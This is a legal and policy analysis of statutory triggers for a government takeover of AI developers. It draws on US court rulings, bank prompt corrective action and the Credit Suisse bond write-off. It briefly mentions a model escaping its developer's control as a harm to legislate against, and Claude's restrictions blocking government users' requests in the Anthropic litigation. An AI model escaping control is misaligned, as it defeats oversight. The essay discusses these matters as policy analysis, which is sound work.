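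The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation, and that the president had an "inherent power" to prevent one, drawn from all of the office's constitutional powers together. It did not rely on any statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (reprinted by FindLaw), the Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Justice Black's opinion held that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. A commander in chief's authority over a theater of war did not extend to seizing factories at home to settle a labor dispute. Congress could have authorized the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures.

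Truman had statutory triggers available. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act as it then stood, let the president take property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called the act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

Either sample trigger could justify a takeover if it appeared in a statute, but not if it appeared only in an executive order, such as Order 14409. The triggers would differ if a president acted without meeting the condition. Suppose Congress allowed takeovers above 10^26 operations and the president seized a developer whose largest model took 6×10^25. The developer could use its records to show that Congress had not authorized the seizure. But under the danger trigger, the president would only have to find that the danger was unacceptable.

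The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, however precise the trigger is. That requirement would be a serious obstacle to Ackerman's plan to take the industry without paying. But paying compensation doesn't make an unauthorized seizure lawful. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies could sue for their losses later, and the Court replied that its earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking. An order that blocks one model is less likely to count as a taking, since the developer keeps its property and loses only one use of it.

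### Fair notice

Courts can strike down a law for vagueness, as Montana's did with the state's speed law. Under the federal test, a law must give people a reasonable opportunity to know what it forbids, and it must give officials standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

The leading case on business regulation is the Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". When the owner of one shop asked which goods this covered, the village attorney advised clearing a whole section of the store. Testimony showed that village officials were confused about some items and relied heavily on the judgment of the police. The Court upheld the ordinance anyway, because it plainly covered at least some of what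 the shop sold.

Under the opinion, businesses get less protection from vague laws than others because they can be expected to consult the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil rather than criminal, and lets agencies fix some of it with later regulations. It is stricter when a law threatens free speech or another constitutional right. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt. They would work badly for a government takeover, because a civil order that ended a company's independence would get a more lenient review than a small criminal fine.

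In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), an example of stricter review, the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then decide whether it was risky enough to qualify. The Court did not question laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. It also rejected the idea that a vague clause is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it, which weakens part of the reasoning in *Hoffman Estates*.

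The compute trigger would easily pass this test once the statute defined what counts toward the total. The danger trigger would probably pass too if it led only to a civil order, because AI developers have expert lawyers and would face a penalty only after an order had specified what they had to do. It would be much more vulnerable if training an unacceptably dangerous model were a crime. Even then, *Johnson* leaves some doubt about how courts would rule, because they would be judging the danger of a real model by imagining an attack.

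Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says it is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to train a model. If it does, courts might apply the stricter vagueness test to some orders about what a model may refuse or express.

### An intelligible principle

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which cannot pass it on to officials. Congress can let officials decide how to apply a law, provided it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court's latest major case applying this test is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress required only that these contributions be "sufficient", and a group called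 Consumers' Research argued that the lack of a set rate or cap made the law unconstitutional.

Six justices disagreed. They held that "sufficient" set both a floor and a ceiling, because the rest of the statute specified whom the program should help and which services it could fund. They also reasoned that a numerical cap might not limit the agency at all. The Court gave the example of a hypothetical law that let the FCC raise up to $5 trillion, vastly more than the program could cost. Such a law would satisfy the demand for a figure but leave the agency free to do almost as it pleased.

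A compute trigger can have the same defect. If a statute let the Commerce Secretary take "any appropriate action" against developers above 10^26 operations, the number would fix when the power began but give no guidance on how to use it. The danger trigger at least states a purpose, but it is weak because the Court expects more guidance for larger powers. Officials who could take over the leading AI companies would have far more power than those who define a technical term in a grain law, the Court's example of a narrow task. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that lower courts may further develop both this idea of proportionality and the practice of reading a loose phrase in the context of the whole statute. A drafter could therefore strengthen "unacceptable danger" by listing the harms that count and the factors officials must consider.

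The risk that a court will strike down a statute for excessive delegation is small. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has done so only twice, both times in 1935.

The Constitution also limits how much power a statute can give private parties, which matters more for triggers that depend on outside testers. The FCC relies on a private company for the financial projections used to set the contributions, and the Court allowed this because the FCC reviews the figures and has the final say. The Court had earlier struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. A statute that required the state to take over a developer whenever a private evaluator reported a certain score might meet the same objection, especially if the evaluator also chose the test. Letting an official revise the finding would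 answer the objection but reintroduce some discretion.

### Clear words for large powers

The Supreme Court has often required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court refused to read those words as permission to force a nationwide move away from coal.

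The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and the rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. The Court held that the law did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Three other justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, and three dissented.

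So the emergency point is not binding precedent, and even Roberts's treatment of foreign affairs depended partly on Congress's exclusive power to impose peacetime tariffs. But a government takeover of an AI developer would raise a similar problem, since under *Youngstown* the power to take private property also belongs to Congress.

The doctrine applies more to the grant of power than to the condition for using it. If Congress wrote "The Secretary may regulate any developer above 10^26 operations," the condition would be precise, but a court could easily refuse to read "regulate" as including a takeover. Under this doctrine, it would be safer to write "The Secretary may take operational control of any developer whose model poses an unacceptable danger to national security," because that wording clearly authorizes a takeover, even though the condition is vague.

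Roberts noted that when Congress delegates its tariff powers, it usually sets limits, such as a 50 percent cap, a 150-day time limit or a required investigation. Limits like these help show that Congress considered a power and meant to grant it. In a law allowing the takeover of an AI developer, a maximum duration might show this just as well as a compute threshold.

### Who settles an unclear word

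For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* reports that Justice Kavanaugh thinks this change and the major questions doctrine have greatly eased concerns about broad delegations.

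Under the compute trigger, a judge rather than the Commerce Department would therefore decide whether "training" included the production of synthetic data, and that ruling could settle the question for every developer. The danger trigger gives judges less to interpret. They could decide whether "national security" includes damage to the economy, but they can't work out how much danger is unacceptable from the meaning of the word. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may leave such judgements to an agency, in which case the court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The delegation would be even clearer if Congress wrote "that the Secretary finds unacceptable".

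### Deference on national security

Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government's predictions about security threats. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave substantial weight to the government's view of what China might do with Americans' data. But Congress had named TikTok in the statute, so the justices did not have to decide whether an official had applied a vague trigger correctly.

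Two rulings about Anthropic come closer. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two related statutes.

In August, the Northern District of California ruled against the government in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The judge found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that officials could not trust the company. Days before the designation, the Defense Secretary had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's services, which would have implied that they were essential.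 The judge accepted that officials deserve deference on security but held that national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld an exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. That law defines supply chain risk in some detail, as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or spy on its users. The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit's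 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

The statutes and the evidence differed, so the rulings do not flatly contradict each other. Both cases concern what the government and its contractors buy, a milder power than stopping a company from selling to anyone. Neither dispute is over. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

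Timing may matter as much as the final ruling. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a conflict. The designation stayed in force for more than five months before the court ruled, a long time for a developer whose models may be out of date within a year.

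Judicial deference to the government would hardly affect cases under the compute trigger, because a judge can check a compute total against records. It could decide a case under the danger trigger, because a court would seldom replace the government's estimate of the danger with its own. The court would still look for written reasons, supporting evidence and signs that the stated reason was a pretext. Congress can change this by statute, and Anthropic's draft bill would do so by having a judge decide without deference.

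### The Defense Production Act

Congress has passed a law with a condition at least as vague as "unacceptable danger". The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate their goods and services among customers "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks national defense requires. The trigger is the president's own opinion, and the act does not require any finding about what a model can do. As of Rozenshtein's analysis in February 2026, Congress had extended the act through September of that year.

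The act clearly allows the government to demand priority use of an existing model. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to make something it does not already sell. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would find it harder to make Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions than to make it sell the existing model on different terms. The major questions doctrine would count against the more ambitious demands, although Congress clearly meant the act to allow some compulsion.

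Officials may not need to win that argument. A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. The threat of an order alone may make the company negotiate.

### A clear grant is usually enough

Under these doctrines, a drafter needs a clear grant of power much more than a precise condition. A statute would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge if it expressly let the Commerce Secretary take control of a developer whose model posed an "unacceptable danger to national security" and required notice, written reasons and a hearing first. Listing the relevant harms would improve its chances. The drafter would face strong legal pressure to write something close to a precise rule only if the statute imposed criminal penalties or restricted speech.

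Legislators who want the trigger to bind officials would have to make it precise themselves. Precision would help most with the duty to act, because a court can much more readily order an official to take a definite step than to conclude that a model is dangerous. Even then, someone with standing (the right to bring the case) would have to sue. A developer that loses control of its company plainly has standing, but a member of the public who fears a model that officials have ignored may not.

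## Numeric triggers for taking over banks

American law already contains a precise trigger for taking over private companies. Under a 1991 law, federal officials must take increasingly severe steps against a bank as its capital falls below successive numeric thresholds, usually ending with its closure or sale. Officials have used this system, known as prompt corrective action (PCA), on hundreds of banks, so there is evidence of how well it works.

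A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. If a bank owns loans and bonds worth $100 million and owes depositors and other lenders $92 million, its capital is $8 million. The owners bear the first $8 million of any losses. Much of any further loss falls on the federal Deposit Insurance Fund, which generally covers each depositor up to $250,000.

### Thrifts that stayed open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages that lasted decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, more than 400 thrifts were insolvent on a strict measure of capital, but the government kept most of them open. It lowered their capital requirement and let them count as capital some items that ordinary accounting leaves out. Their insurance fund also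 lacked the money to close them all. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost of about $150 billion, most of which taxpayers paid.

Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent bank have reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it costs the insurer $5 million and leaves the owners with nothing. If it stays open, it can make a bet with a 40 percent chance of gaining $15 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $20 million. The bet loses $6 million on average, but the owners keep $10 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so it is worth $4 million to them. The insurer's expected loss rises to $15 million (0.6 × $25 million).

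Regulators of ordinary banks were also slow to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that struggled to meet their capital requirements. In March 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of these cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" to make such action compulsory. The full report, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), followed in April. It found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks, and that in about half the cases their efforts improved neither the bank's capital nor the underlying problem.

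Congress passed PCA in November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in December. It was the kind of commitment Kydland and Prescott recommend, meant to bind officials who would otherwise keep finding reasons to give a failing bank more time.

### Five categories

The law classifies banks by several capital ratios. Two of them divide Tier 1 capital and total capital, respectively, by risk-weighted assets, which count business loans in full and cash as zero. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, and total capital adds limited amounts of certain debts and reserves. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all assets, without weighting them by risk. The table gives the levels in force when GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed the system. Regulators raised the Tier 1 levels in 2015 and added a ratio for common equity.

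| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
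| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one forced change, such as selling shares or dismissing directors |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | A receiver or conservator, generally within 90 days |

The last category, critically undercapitalized, has its own measure and applies to a bank whose tangible equity (roughly Tier 1 capital without assets such as goodwill) is 2 percent or less of its total assets.

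A bank falls into one of the lower categories if it fails any single ratio. GAO gives the example of a growing bank that has 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital but is undercapitalized because its leverage ratio is only 3.5 percent. Congress therefore never had to decide how much each ratio should count, which anyone writing a trigger that combines several AI measures would have to do.

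Congress let regulators set most of the numbers but tightly limited their choice of the one that leads to a takeover. Under section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, this critical level must be at least 2 percent of total assets and, above that floor, no more than 65 percent of the required leverage minimum. With a leverage minimum of 4 percent, regulators could choose only a level from 2 to 2.6 percent, so they could not save a favored bank by lowering it to 1 percent.

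Once a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it. The regulator may take a different action if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which manages the deposit insurance fund, agrees and the regulator records why that action would better limit the fund's losses. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless both agencies renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is keeping to its capital plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable.

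PCA is binding in two of the three senses that matter for an AI trigger. A bank can work out what will happen at each level, and officials must act. But PCA does not stop officials from acting earlier. They can move a bank to a lower category if they find, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it is in an unsafe condition, and other laws let them close a bank that cannot pay its debts. Congress set firmer limits for credit unions in the parallel section of the U.S. Code, which forbids their regulator's board to downgrade a credit union for reasons unrelated to its safety and soundness, or to delegate that decision.

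### A decline on paper

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets, which risk-weighting reduces to $700 million. It has $60 million of Tier 1 capital, all of it tangible equity, and $12 million of other capital. Then its business loans start to go bad, and each dollar of loss reduces both its assets and its capital.

| End of quarter | Losses so far | Tier 1 capital | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
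|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | $60m | 10.3% | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| 1 | $10m | $50m | 9.0% | 5.1% | Adequately capitalized |
| 2 | $22m | $38m | 7.4% | 3.9% | Undercapitalized |
| 3 | $34m | $26m | 5.7% | 2.7% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 4 | $42m | $18m | 4.6% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

Losses of 4.2 percent of assets take the bank from the top category to the bottom in a year. After the second quarter, when it is undercapitalized, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has another 60 days to decide on it. Those 105 days are longer than a quarter, so the bank could become significantly undercapitalized before the plan is approved.

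At the end of the year the bank still has $18 million more than it owes. If its accounts are right and a receiver sells everything at book value, the insurance fund loses nothing. The 2 percent level is supposed to produce this result by closing banks while they still have some capital.

### What happened after 2008

The triggers did not work as intended in the financial crisis. GAO examined every bank that failed or fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of the 569 banks that fell into those categories, 270 failed, and all 270 cost the insurance fund money. Only 30 of the others were open, adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks when the period ended. Another 25 banks failed without officials ever classing them as undercapitalized.

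The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through PCA and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If a bank with 2 percent capital on its books costs its insurer 28 percent of its assets, the receiver recovered about 30 percent less than the assets' book value. Falling prices and a hurried sale would explain some of that gap, but much of it was probably losses that the banks had not yet reported.

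GAO's comparison can't show whether the law is worth having, because it covers 270 failed banks and only 25 others, which tended to be larger, and because nobody can observe the same crisis without PCA. It also leaves out banks that the law kept out of trouble. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. That extra capital makes banks safer, as Congress wanted, but an AI developer that trains a model just below a compute threshold may end up with one almost as dangerous as a model above it.

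The study is more persuasive on why the trigger came late. Borrowers stop paying well before a bank records its losses, and capital falls only after it does. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.29 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.64 percent at comparable healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

Many banks also lost capital too fast to move through PCA's stages in order. Of the 270 that went through PCA and failed, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when the process began. One bank in GAO's case studies went on a watch list at the end of 2007 but did not enter PCA until September 2009, when it was already in the lowest capital category.

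Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a watch or review list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Officials had discretion to act throughout, but they took no enforcement action outside prompt corrective action (PCA) until the last 180 days before failure at half of a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures, so regulators learned during the crisis. Still, the early record is evidence against the idea that well-informed officials will act without a duty to do so.

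The duty also seems to have helped officials who wanted to close banks. Federal regulators told GAO that PCA enabled state officials, who often faced heavy pressure to spare critically undercapitalized banks, to close them. The 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank, which the FDIC said led to higher bids.

Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change PCA. Their favorite options were to take account of each bank's risks, raise the capital thresholds and add another trigger. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers that would force them to act earlier. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) favored a ratio that takes bad loans into account and that depositors could also use to monitor their bank.

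Early signs are less certain, however. GAO built a statistical model from measures such as earnings, bad loans and easily sold securities. For early 2008, the model's average estimated chance of failure over the next year was about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering PCA, and 3 percent for healthy banks. The difference is a useful warning, but if the estimates were accurate, closing every bank with a 20 percent chance of failure would mean closing four banks that would have survived for each one that would have failed. Such a measure is better suited to triggering an inspection than a takeover.

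### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California was well capitalized on every ratio at the end of 2022, but it failed on March 10, 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their market value fell as rates rose. Because it had said it would hold most of these bonds until they matured, accounting rules let it keep them on its books at close to what it had paid. They were worth about $15 billion less than that, a gap nearly as large as its parent company's $16 billion of equity.

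On March 8 the company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the following morning. California's regulator closed the bank for insolvency and lack of cash, without using PCA.

The definition of capital, and in particular the choice of how to value bonds, affected the result more than the 2 percent threshold Congress had set in the statute. On the reported figures, equity was almost 8 percent of about $212 billion in assets. Subtracting the $15 billion loss from both leaves roughly $1 billion of equity and $197 billion of assets, a ratio well under 1 percent. This rough calculation ignores taxes and the value of the bank's low-interest deposits, but it puts the company far below the threshold months before the run.

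### "Failing or likely to fail"

European Union law uses a standard for the same decision. Authorities can find that a bank is "failing or likely to fail" if it has broken the conditions of its license, owes more than it owns, cannot pay its debts or needs extraordinary public support. Each of the first three grounds also applies if it will be met in the near future. Before taking over the bank, authorities must also find that no private solution would work in time and that a takeover is in the public interest.

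This test covers a sudden run, which capital ratios do not. In June 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) found that Spain's Banco Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts, and within a day the authorities had sold it to Santander for one euro. But the test leaves room for delay. Later that month the ECB declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region failing, after both had repeatedly broken their capital requirements and been given time to raise capital. The same legal wording applied in both cases, and it did not specify how long officials should wait.

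### The Credit Suisse bonds

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds whose contracts contained both a rule and a standard. Such bonds pay high interest because investors can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. The bonds could be written off if the bank's main capital ratio fell below a set level, which was 7 percent in many of the bonds. They could also be written off after a "viability event", which depended on the regulator's judgement that the bank could not survive without a write-off or extraordinary state support.

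Credit Suisse's ratio was about 14 percent at the end of 2022, twice that level. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the government arranged a sale of the bank to UBS over a weekend. On March 19 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of 16.5 billion francs ($20.5 billion at the rate in Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025)). FINMA relied on the viability event, existing statutes and an emergency provision that the government had adopted the same day. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received some UBS shares.

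About 3,000 investors appealed. In October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court announced that it had revoked FINMA's order in a test case (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court held that the viability event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had helped it with cash, not capital. It also found the statutes too vague to justify taking investors' property, and the emergency provision unconstitutional. It has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off.

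CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from the University of Geneva's banking law center, explains how the judges reached this result. They read the contract as investors would and resolved doubts against the bank that issued it. They reasoned that only a need for capital could trigger the clause, since AT1 bonds exist to replenish capital. It also helped the investors that Credit Suisse had said in an email on the afternoon of March 19 that the terms did not allow a write-off.

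CDBF thinks this was too formal. Credit Suisse met its requirements on paper but no longer had enough capital to persuade customers to stay, and the loss of confidence would eventually have used up that capital too. The write-off can hardly have surprised investors, since the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before that weekend. CDBF also argues that the government had itself decided there was an emergency and left FINMA to judge only whether a write-off was necessary and proportionate.

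FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS said it would appeal too, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025). The case was still pending when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) appeared on October 22, 2026. Two other decisions suggest that the bond ruling may be overturned. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court had just overturned the same lower court's decision on the cancellation of Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, and Bilanz adds that the Supreme Court faulted the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, describe another decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. But those cases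 involved different claims, and the bonds raise separate questions about the contract and property.

Whatever the outcome, the vague trigger let officials act in a weekend but left it unclear for more than three years whether they had acted lawfully. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the Swiss government published new provisions in October 2025 to define FINMA's powers in a viability event.

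### From capital to capability

PCA relies on capital, which accounting rules define and every US bank reports each quarter in the same form. The definition can be a bad one, as Silicon Valley Bank shows, but outsiders could at least see the bank's bond losses in its published accounts and subtract them from its capital. A legislator who wanted to copy PCA for AI would have no such common measure of what a model can do, and a model's test score depends on how hard the testers tried.

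Bank failures are also common enough to study. GAO could use 295 failures from a period of under five years to compare failed banks with healthy ones and measure how early each warning sign appeared. There is no sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how dangerous a model is at a given score, and the trigger is meant to prevent the catastrophes that would provide one.

A critically undercapitalized bank is also nearly worthless to its owners, so they have little left to defend or to claim as compensation, whereas a capability trigger would apply to a developer just after it had built its most valuable product. The developer's owners would fight harder, compensating them would cost much more, and officials would have more reason to hesitate. Giving 90 days' notice would also be riskier than it is for a bank, since someone could copy or publish the model's weights in that time.

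Other lessons from banking apply better to AI. Just as capital falls after loans go bad, a capability test comes after the developer has trained the model and perhaps begun using it internally. Models can also skip intermediate thresholds, as banks did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, so intermediate thresholds would have given no warning between the two. Rules for AI would need to let officials go straight to the measure that a result warrants, without first taking the milder ones.

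Better testing may not be enough to make officials act. Bank regulators had put most of the banks that failed on watch lists well over a year beforehand, and often did little. AI officials may respond to an alarming evaluation in the same way, particularly if the developer is popular or a foreign rival is close behind. Prompt corrective action addressed this problem by giving regulators a deadline and requiring them to explain any other course in writing and get a second agency's consent. A legislature could attach the same requirements to an AI trigger even if deciding whether the trigger had been met still took some judgement.

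Drafters who put a general phrase beside a number, to catch whatever the number misses, may find that courts read the phrase narrowly, as in the Credit Suisse ruling. The Swiss judges read the general clause in light of the bonds' purpose of replenishing capital, so it did not cover a run on a bank whose capital ratio looked healthy. A US court might similarly read "or otherwise poses an unacceptable danger", placed after a list of hacking scores, as referring only to hacking. If legislators also want the phrase to cover biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, they should say so in the statute.

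## Combining rules and standards, and whether discretion returns

A bank's capital ratio has a sharp cut-off because accountants have agreed how to calculate it and officials have chosen a number. Nobody has found a similar cut-off in what AI models can do, and a sceptic can turn this into an argument against capability triggers in general:

1. Dangerous capability has no sharp edge. Models get better at hacking or biology by degrees, and no single improvement turns a safe model into a dangerous one.
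2. So every trigger based on dangerous capability needs someone to judge whether a model has enough of it.
3. Whoever makes that judgement has discretion, because either answer is lawful.
4. So an escalation ladder agreed in advance is no different from a seizure that officials decide on the day.

This collapse argument is also a problem for the if-then commitments that Karnofsky and the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024. Much of the appeal of these commitments is that people who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. If the argument is right, these people have only postponed their disagreement until somebody asks whether the capability has arrived.

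### Cars, roller skates and chicken coops

The claim about sharp edges is true. If a model that breaks into a test network in 80 percent of attempts is dangerous, then surely one that succeeds in 79 percent is too. Repeating this reasoning one percentage point at a time leads to the conclusion that a model that never succeeds is also dangerous.

Ordinary words have the same problem. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits the best-known example in legal philosophy, an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a park. H.L.A. Hart used it in 1958 to argue that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty". A car is plainly a vehicle, but people could reasonably disagree about roller skates.

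Careful drafting cannot remove the uncertain cases, as Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Lawmakers who ban vehicles in a park have decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car. Similarly, legislators who write "hardened network" may have a bank in mind and no view about a school whose computers update automatically.

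But doubt about whether a rule on vehicles covers roller skates does not create doubt about whether it covers cars. Applying the rule to a car takes judgement only in the weak sense that someone has to recognize a car, and an official who lets one in has broken the rule. A vague AI trigger can also have clear cases. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network on every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. "Can reliably break into a hardened network" is a vague phrase, but few experts who accepted the test would classify those two models the same way. A compute trigger is cruder but requires even less judgement.

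Courts also settle doubtful cases as they arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr* (1951), in which an English farmer fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tires. Local magistrates acquitted the farmer, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. Both readings were defensible before the ruling, but afterward it was clear that towing a coop on iron wheels along a road broke the law.

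### When a judgement is also a free choice

Hart accepts that the official's decision in a borderline case is "in effect a choice", even if it is neither arbitrary nor irrational. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott goes further in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), arguing that courts often cannot decide a case by giving effect to what the law requires, and cannot always treat like cases alike. Endicott's later book, *Vagueness in Law* (2000), adds that both the law and its wording are vague, which suggests that better wording would not solve the problem.

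Endicott nevertheless denies that vagueness makes the rule of law unattainable. Judges have a separate duty to resolve disputes, including disputes that the law does not settle. On this view, a ruling on a borderline model can be legitimate even though the opposite ruling would also have been legitimate.

Philosophers still disagree about how much discretion officials have in applying vague laws. In *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion*, Asgeirsson finds it hard to reconcile the common view that officials may decide an indeterminate case either way with the equally plausible view that all reasons for action are knowable. Silk distinguishes what words mean from the norms judges follow in interpreting a law, and doubts that a theory of vague language settles much about discretion. This helps drafters, because a legislature can change some of those norms by statute.

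A ladder would leave officials less discretion than an improvised seizure, even if they had complete freedom in borderline cases. Suppose a regulator examines 30 models in a year, of which 24 are clearly harmless, two are clearly dangerous and four are doubtful. Under a binding trigger, officials would have a free choice about only the four doubtful models, rather than about all 30 as they would if they decided on the day.

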